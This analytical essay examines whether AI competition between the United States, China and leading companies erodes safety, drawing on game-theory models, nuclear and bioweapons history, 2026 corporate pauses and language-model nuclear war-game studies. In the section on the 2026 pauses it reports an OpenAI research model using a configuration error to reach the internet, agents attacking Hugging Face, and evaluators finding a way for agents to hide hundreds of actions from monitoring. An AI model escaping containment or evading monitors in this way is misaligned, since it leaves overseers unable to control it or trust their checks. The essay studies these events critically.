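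In the first row, the countries will race if they put C below 1.6 and pause if they put it above 8.9. In between, each does what it expects the other to do. A gap between the countries makes agreement harder. If one has a lead of 0.2, the leader is willing to pause whenever its rival does, but the laggard will do so only if it puts C above about 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

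The two papers differ on whether holding back makes a disaster less likely. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the first country doesn't, so waiting gives up the prize without making a disaster less likely. Roussel and colleagues assume that the rival might pause as well, and that a careful country might still win, so waiting can prevent a catastrophe. Tan's nuclear comparison shows how much the rival's response matters. With a winner-takes-all prize, if nobody would deploy AGI when a country held back, that country's condition for deploying would be the same as the condition for a nuclear first strike, which takes the damage into account.

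Tan's cancellation is also fragile because it requires the rival's system to be exactly as dangerous as one's own. Suppose the rival needs another year and learns enough in that time to raise its chance of a safe system from 80 to 85 per cent. With damage of 1,000, the prize needed to justify deploying first rises from 12.5 to 75. Tan's model already assumes that safety improves with time, so waiting may be better even when the rival is certain to deploy eventually.

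The opposite belief, that one's own system is safer than the rival's, is more worrying. If a government thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 75 per cent, and it estimates the damage at 1,000, it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. It matters to anyone who wants the careful side to keep its lead, because the people most afraid of a disaster then have the strongest reason to hurry, and both sides may believe they are the careful one.

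The model in Roussel and colleagues' paper makes restraint look easier than it would be. In the model, a "pause" removes all danger and one country still wins superintelligence in the end, so pausing only costs the countries speed. But a moratorium that lasts until somebody solves the safety problem might leave both countries without superintelligence for decades. The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control is mostly Western opinion polls, expert statements and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, which are little guide to what the Chinese government believes. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

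The papers disagree about how a serious but survivable AI accident would affect the race. Tan expects it to change little unless it leads governments to change the rewards for racing. Tan also expects it to speed up a country that trusts its own safety measures more than its rival's. In the other model, an accident that raised both governments' estimates of C could move them from a race to a pause.

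In each of these models, a smaller prize for the winner would help. With damage of 100 and the other numbers above, Tan's formula implies that promising the loser 40 per cent of the benefits would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two countries together. Requiring the developer to deposit twice the damage before deploying an uncertified system would do the same, though Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit that large against a global catastrophe. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to share, and a rival who foresaw this would keep racing.

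### The numbers nobody has

None of these papers measures enmity. Armstrong and colleagues place it on a scale from 0 to 1, according to where losing falls between victory and disaster, so the scale can represent disasters much worse than losing. If a government values victory at 1, losing at 0 and extinction at −9, losing is a tenth of the way down from victory to extinction and enmity is 0.1. A capability gap of 0.1 would then be enough for complete safety. A leader who thinks defeat is nearly as bad as extinction has an enmity close to 1, and the same gap gives a 90 per cent chance of disaster. The models can therefore predict safety or likely disaster, depending on the level of enmity, which officials have never stated and may not know.

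The models also treat each state as one player with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American presidents face elections every four years, and that a choice that helps a party win may harm the country. If the real race is between American companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think, the number of teams and the enmity between them matter more than the enmity between the United States and China.

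A race also needs a prize for coming first. Hatz found that scholars tend not to call competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology. The models fit a sudden leap to superintelligence much better than gradual competition over targeting software or factory robots, where a country that comes second this year can still benefit next year.

Finally, all the models assume that safety slows development, and most of the danger in them follows from this assumption. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, moving from no precautions to complete safety sets a team back by one unit of capability. If it set the team back by half a unit, the leader in the first example would choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe accept that the design that gives a state the greatest advantage may sometimes also reduce some of the shared risks, and they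 claim only that serious trade-offs are common enough to study. Even in a race, developers would take the time-saving precautions that Parrack described. The models are about precautions that slow developers down, such as waiting a year to understand a system that already seems to work.

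## Does competition reduce safety? The record

The models leave out much of what makes real organisations careless, so we should compare them with what governments and companies have done. The best-known cases come from weapons programmes, and are known because something went wrong or nearly did. We cannot measure how much danger rivalry adds by counting disasters, because nobody keeps a list of rivalries that passed without an accident. It is more useful to look at what happened when a rivalry faded, or when two rivals behaved differently.

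### The Manhattan Project

The United States set out to build an atomic bomb because physicists feared that Germany would build one first. In 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale effort, but the Allies did not know this. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German physicists were far behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of that year because he had joined it only to deter a German bomb. Hardly any of his colleagues followed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that his staff never worked harder than they did between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima in August.

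By then the main aim was to defeat Japan, though some officials also wanted a stronger position against the Soviet Union. The project's leaders tested the first bomb on 16 July, the day before the Potsdam conference with Stalin opened. They did not warn the people living downwind, partly because they were in a hurry and partly because a warning would have given away the secret.

Secrecy did less to keep out the Soviet Union. In Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy, Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos. He concludes that an AI project with equally good security would still leak its main ideas, so its leaders should not count on a lead to give them time for safety work at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in that review, argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations.

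Two fatal accidents with a plutonium core at Los Alamos came after the race to build the bomb was over. Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto the core in August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender. Nine months later, Louis Slotin's screwdriver slipped while he was using it to hold apart two parts of an assembly around the same core. Both men died of radiation poisoning, and safer working methods would probably have saved them.

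The Manhattan Project is therefore better evidence about stopping a programme than about safety. It began out of fear of a rival but continued after the rival had failed, because by then other people had found other uses for the bomb. If the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence and then learned that China had no such programme, it might well carry on too.

### Soviet biological weapons

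In 1969 President Nixon gave up America's offensive biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it hidden in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. The two countries made opposite choices in the same rivalry, so rivalry alone can't explain either choice. Nixon already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. On the Soviet side, the treaty provided no inspectors to check compliance, and staff at the institutes wanted work.

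The Soviets were also competing with a rival they had partly imagined. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed that the Americans were secretly cheating as well. He changed his mind when he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson and his colleagues investigated after the Soviet Union collapsed and reported in *Science* in 1994 that at least 66 people had died. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind of the plant. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

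According to Alibek, one shift removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Such mistakes can also happen without an arms race. In Birmingham, England, in 1978, smallpox killed a photographer who worked in the same building as a university laboratory whose research had no military purpose.

Without military rivalry, the Sverdlovsk plant would probably not have been making anthrax in such quantities, and officials would have had less reason to hide the cause from the doctors treating the victims. Secrecy is a competing explanation for the harm, but it is also partly a result of rivalry. Soviet officials hid civilian disasters too, however, so some of the secrecy would have remained without the rivalry.

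### Nuclear weapons safety

In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The bomber was in the air because the United States kept some armed aircraft flying at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. This policy protected the country's second-strike capability but made an accident more likely.

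The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If each accident had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 32 caused one. Some of the early accidents also involved bombs without their nuclear cores, so they provide no evidence about the safety of complete weapons.

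Better designs spread slowly. Officials first put code locks on weapons in Europe, mainly to stop allies or rogue officers from using them. The commanders of America's own bombers and missiles resisted the locks for years, fearing that a missing code might prevent retaliation. A modern electrical system that prevents an accidental signal from setting off a weapon first entered service in 1977, but in 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that only about half of the stockpile had it. The panel also found that the Navy had chosen an explosive more likely to go off in an accident for its newest submarine warhead, because the safer one was heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

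The Navy made the trade-off assumed in the formal models. The delay in fitting the electrical system also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that refitting old weapons competed for money with building new ones.

Yet safety improved a great deal while the rivalry continued. The United States fitted the locks to its weapons in Europe around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an American early-warning base in Greenland. An accidental nuclear explosion there might have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, so even officers intent on competing with the Soviet Union had a reason to prevent one. The United States soon stopped flying armed bombers on constant alert. By then it had missiles in submarines and underground silos, so it could end the flights without losing its ability to retaliate.

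### "Speed wins"

The clearest official statement about speed and safety in AI is a memorandum of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He described military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

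Under Hegseth's orders, suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and the department will make this a main test when choosing what to buy. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles.

The 30-day target is hard to reconcile with traditional safety engineering. The shutdown system in the earlier example needed 1,500 tests, which would take all 30 days at 50 realistic tests a day, and by then a newer model may have arrived. Software can run many tests automatically, but realistic trials with soldiers and weapons are slower. The developer will have tested the model before release, but probably not for choosing targets.

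Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* objects that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of how much AI helps with missions. But he asked for monthly reports on deployment speed and no equivalent reports on accidents. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* finds the same trade-off between speed and reliability in the Navy's AI strategy. It also reports that daily users of the department's main AI platform rose from 80,000 at launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Many of them use it for routine office work, so the growth is weak evidence of how carefully the armed forces test AI for combat.

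The memorandum is strong evidence that fear of falling behind can change official rules, but much weaker evidence that the new rules have caused accidents. Outsiders may not hear about accidents in classified systems.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violated Americans' rights. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed him to keep its products out of military contracts.

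Anthropic challenged both decisions and won one case. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals judges did not think Anthropic had acted maliciously, but held that the second law did not require malice and that the department could reasonably fear deaths if Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to change the model through updates.

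Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Also on 20 November, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic was still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained of bans on battlefield management and weapons development, which are broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes.

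Competition among suppliers weakened Anthropic's position. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, in its classified systems. If one company insists on a limit and the others don't, the limit may change only who gets the contract. Anthropic still kept its limits, and Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude. A company that refuses a government can sometimes make up its losses from customers at home.

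The dispute has causes other than rivalry with China. Any army would dislike a supplier whose product might refuse an order, and the California judge found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition weakened a safety commitment at Anthropic in February 2026, when the company rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not have to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic gave competition as the reason, arguing that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

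OpenAI had already made a similar allowance in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

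Such a clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company's refusal prevents less harm. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system is a new danger even if the first already exists. And if several companies have the same clause, one careless release can give each of them a reason to relax, with each relaxation making the next easier to justify.

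### The pauses of 2026

The same companies then slowed down, although both still faced competition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August slowdown to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

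Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A permanent overhead of that size would mean a delay of a little under a month, by the doubling rule used earlier for the American lead.

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in widely used data compression software, and that training resumed on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially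 exploit" without its monitors detecting them.

The outside evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research were less reassuring. They said in October that, in a review earlier in the year, they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had finished the model and could have sold it, and competitors were ready to take the customers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman had acknowledged in September that putting more emphasis on safety would involve a tradeoff, but he thought it worthwhile.

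Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei says that AI tools are uncovering flaws on a similar scale across the industry, so the number may not reflect years of haste at Anthropic.

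Epoch estimates that America leads China by seven months. Six weeks is about a fifth of that lead, and 11 days is about a twentieth. These delays matter, but they are short compared with the year or more that some researchers think safety requires. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since a company whose agents break into other organisations can expect lawsuits and angry customers. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because it did not follow an accident. It came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so a company's written policy may be a poor guide to what it will do.

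Another of Anthropic's measures gives a rough idea of how much competition limits caution. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for about a fifth as long as it would if its American competitors had to wait too. Anthropic may be waiting less partly because it is trying out a new procedure, but fear of falling behind probably explains much of the difference.

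### Companies and states

Competition between companies can sometimes improve safety, because they also compete for staff. When new employees join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's success, and thezvi worries that applicants may praise a practice just to fit in. Armies have no close equivalent, since a Chinese engineer who dislikes his country's safety standards cannot easily go to work for the Pentagon.

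A company that loses a race may lose a fortune, but a government may think its survival is at stake. A government can also make all the companies under it slow down at once. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* asks for shared standards because the company has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors are equally careful. It adds that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". The US and Chinese governments face the same uncertainty, but no authority can impose a standard on both.

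In other ways, pausing is harder for companies. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, while Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind. A short pause is therefore more likely to make Anthropic lose its place among American companies than to make the United States lose its lead. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will risk losing their place, at least for a few weeks, but they are weak evidence about whether a government would risk losing its country's lead.

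Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Extending the delay while Google pulled ahead would be much stronger evidence that a company can put safety first under competition than anything Anthropic has done so far.

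## What advanced AI would do to nuclear deterrence

The risk a government takes by slowing AI development depends partly on what a rival could do with a lead. So far, a secure second strike has protected even weak countries from much stronger ones. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. If AI could take that protection away, a country that fell behind might not survive.

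Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that superintelligence could bring a "wonder weapon" able to get past any cyber defence and disable an enemy's command systems. The political scientist James Fearon, writing for Perry World House, thinks that even a superintelligence probably could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear state. He argues that if we may imagine any power the laws of physics allow, no defence is ever good enough and there is nothing left to discuss. He asks instead what a superintelligence would struggle to do. He says it could not, for example, predict a coin toss that a general makes in private to choose a plan of attack, or rehearse destroying a real enemy's arsenal.

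### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at about the same time, including those on submarines in the deep ocean and on trucks that move around. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can move 20 kilometres during a half-hour missile flight. AI could help an attacker track these weapons by combining data from satellites, sonar and other sensors much faster than people can.

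Suppose a country has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33 per cent chance of destroying all 110. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a method that reveals one submarine would probably reveal the rest. The attacker might then destroy the whole fleet or miss all of it, and could not find out which without starting the war. Fearon emphasises this uncertainty, and doubts that any AI could reliably estimate a strike's chance of success, because a strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together.

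The defender can also make the search harder. If it hides 100 launchers among 900 convincing decoys, the attacker faces 1,000 targets. Aiming two warheads at each would take 2,000 warheads, more than the 1,550 that the New START treaty used to allow the United States and Russia each to deploy. Fearon notes that if submarines ever became easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of foreign navies.

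Fearon also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one. But an attacker might need only a good approximation. The bigger obstacle is that the attacker could not realistically test the strike beforehand.

Fearon's conclusion applies to forces that are large, varied and well hidden, and some nuclear forces are not. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker might have to find only that one and bomb the others in port. Defenders also need time to respond, since a navy can send more of its submarines to sea within weeks but needs years to build new ones. Fearon expects them to have that time because an attacker must also turn its ideas into factories, weapons and trained crews. They could have less time if AI greatly sped up an attacker's manufacturing before anyone else's.

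### Missile defence

The other way to escape retaliation is a near-perfect missile defence, but Fearon thinks this faces even worse engineering obstacles than a disarming strike. An attacker can overwhelm a defence with decoys or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. It can also avoid missiles by smuggling small bombs across a border or sending uncrewed submarines into ports. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

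Fearon mostly considers disarming strikes and missile defence separately, but an attacker could combine them. In the table, the victim starts with 600 warheads, roughly China's estimated total in 2025. The other numbers are invented.

| Share destroyed before launch | Share of the rest that the defence stops | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 600 |
| 90% | None | 60 |
| None | 95% | 30 |
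| 90% | 95% | 3 |

Three nuclear explosions could still kill millions of people, which would deter almost any leader in peacetime. The victim could also triple its arsenal, so that nine warheads got through. But a leader who already thought war was certain might prefer three explosions to 600. AI could therefore weaken deterrence even if neither disarming strikes nor missile defences became perfect.

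The countermeasures have dangers of their own. Somebody could find or steal a bomb hidden in a foreign city. A missile programmed to ignore outside signals would be safe from hackers, but nobody could call it back. Fearon accepts that governments trying to restore their deterrents may create new risks, so AI could make nuclear war more likely even if deterrence survives.

### Cyberattacks on command systems

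An attacker that cannot find the weapons might try to stop the order to fire them. Fearon proposes keeping command systems strictly disconnected from outside networks and protecting radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Disconnection is incomplete protection, since Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection. Fearon admits he has no answer if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, though he suspects that a world with such an AI would have even more urgent problems.

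An attacker that cut communications would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before technicians restored contact. Some countries have prepared for a loss of contact. Every British prime minister, for example, writes letters telling the commanders of the missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. These letters make a cyberattack on London much less useful, but they also mean that a few people at sea could start or widen a nuclear war.

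Fearon suggests that cyberattacks might encourage peace by making governments less confident in any complicated operation, since a government planning an attack could not be sure that its own systems were free of intruders. This works only if both sides are about equally exposed. If one country could use AI to clear intruders from its own networks and disable its rival's, it might become bolder.

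### Why a false belief could be enough

In 2018, after a series of workshops on AI and nuclear war, RAND concluded that rivals' perceptions of AI would affect nuclear strategy at least as much as its actual capabilities. The ability to find every enemy launcher would be so valuable that states might pursue it even if it was nearly impossible, and their attempts might frighten rivals.

A simple calculation shows why fear is dangerous. A government in a crisis thinks there is some chance that its rival is about to attack. If it cares only about limiting its losses, it does better to strike first when

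chance of being attacked > loss from striking first ÷ loss from being struck first.

When both countries have a dependable second strike, a government loses about as much by striking first as by being struck first, say 100 either way. It would have to be certain of an attack before it gained anything by striking first. Now suppose its advisers believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI could guide a first strike well enough to cut the loss from striking first to 40. Waiting then has the higher expected loss if the chance of being attacked is above 40 per cent. The rival's advisers can make the same calculation, and because each government knows this, it thinks the other is more likely to attack.

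Fearon thinks a planned attack without a preceding crisis is unlikely, because few leaders would see enough to gain from it. He worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis or at the start of a war. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to launch nuclear weapons.

It is difficult for a country to reassure a rival that it can't track the rival's submarines, because a country that had learned to do so would want to hide it. If the rival knew how the method worked, it could look for a way to defeat it. A denial therefore proves nothing, and boasting that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world makes the rival more likely to believe the worst.

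### Automation and the "dead hand"

A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may give machines a larger part in launching its weapons. The Soviet Union did this with Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", which entered service in the 1980s. By most accounts, officials had to switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to decide whether to launch. They could send up rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

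Perimeter may have made a mistaken Soviet launch less likely. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if they died. But officers in a sealed bunker would have had few ways to check whether the sensors were right. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could hardly deter an American attack.

Rendall and colleagues point out that automation may appeal most to countries that are falling behind. A lead in AI meant to make one country safer could therefore push its rival to trust machines more. Countries may also be tempted to automate because it could strengthen their threats. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that an automated nuclear threat may be more credible because people have less control over it.

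Most nuclear-armed states say they will keep people in control of nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those people. A president can make every decision personally and still rely on software for the warning, the list of possible responses and the forecast of what the enemy will do.

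### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how such software might behave by giving language models invented crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had models run imaginary countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

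*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The study put 214 national security experts into 48 teams to advise an American president, and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then chose a response after learning that it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

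GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. All three models were more cautious than the experts in choosing more often to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 that the president wanted to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, it became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. The models also imitated individuals poorly. Their choices did not differ significantly when the instructions described the advisers as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths.

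The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a fictional nuclear power in a crisis game. They played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, with 329 turns in all. On every turn, each model announced its intended action and then privately chose what to do from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. When a model took a nuclear step, including threats, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

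All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 made extreme choices that the game's random accidents then made worse. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a known deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. A safety test without a deadline would have missed how readily it used nuclear weapons when the game was about to end.

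However, the rules of Payne's game favour escalation. On each turn, territory moves towards whichever side has escalated further, and a side that gains enough territory wins. Both sides lose forces, but a nuclear attack can still bring victory. A model that used nuclear weapons may therefore have been playing the game well. Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear use did not restrain the models, but under these rules they had a strong reason to ignore it.

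Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked models for advice on single decisions. They put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were far more common, with between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, recommending either threatening or using nuclear weapons.

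A small risk per decision adds up over a long crisis, which helps reconcile the two studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. Repetition could therefore explain perhaps half of Payne's result. The rest probably comes from the rules, the deadlines, the hostile opponents and differences between the models.

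The answers in Jensen and colleagues' study were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that a second answer might be very different. Models recommended nuclear threats or use about three times as often for North Korea as for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

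We cannot estimate from these experiments how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so we do not know whether people would have been more careful. Human players in a war game also know that nobody will die. Real leaders can call allies, negotiate in private or ask for more information, and their staff can reject bad advice. The experiments are more useful for finding particular faults. If a model's advice changes when someone repeats the question or adds a deadline, an army has good reason to keep the model out of nuclear planning until the developer fixes the problem.

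### When officers trust machines

People can limit the harm from bad advice if they recognise it, but they can also trust a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or too little. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a satellite warning that American missiles were on their way. Five years later, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

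*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The study compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The cadets were better than this group at judging when to trust the algorithm.

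This is encouraging, because West Point teaches its students about AI and its limits. But the cadets were volunteers answering a short survey, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The survey didn't test how experienced officers would act with only minutes to decide whether missiles were approaching. The study also cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between cadets and the public.

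More accurate machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more of these errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an early-warning system raises ten false alarms a decade and officers catch 99 per cent of them, so that one gets past them every 100 years on average. A new AI system raises only two a decade, but the officers have come to trust it and catch only 90 per cent. A false alarm now gets past them every 50 years on average, twice as often as before.

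### How AI could lower the danger

AI could still help if militaries used it to check attack warnings. It could compare a satellite warning with radar and other evidence and flag discrepancies, or look for an innocent explanation that tired officers had missed. It would be most useful if it could cast doubt on a warning but not confirm one by itself. This rule would reduce false alarms but occasionally delay the response to a real attack.

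Some researchers also hope that AI will make analysis calmer. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions, and Sarah Kreps thinks it could help rivals understand one another. Experiments so far give this hope little support, because models changed their advice when a question was repeated, which makes them of little use as advisers. Payne has a deeper doubt, because fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and a model has no comparable fear of dying in a nuclear war.

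The strongest argument for AI is that it could help nuclear forces survive an attack. It could plan unpredictable routes for mobile launchers, operate decoys and find weaknesses in command networks before an enemy did. A president who knows that enough missiles will survive to retaliate can wait to see whether a warning is real. This benefit does not depend on AI giving wise advice about war. It would be greatest if both sides had it, because a country that had it alone would still face a frightened rival.

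### Nuclear risk or AI risk?

If Fearon is right, the winner of the AI race will not be able to dictate to other nuclear powers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even a very advanced state can impose on others. Nuclear-armed governments would then have less to fear from losing the race, less reason to sabotage a rival's AI projects, and more freedom to slow down for safety. But nuclear weapons would do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI, and little to stop terrorists from using AI to design a pathogen, which worries Fearon more than conquest does. These dangers would give someone choosing between nuclear and AI risk a good reason to work on AI first.

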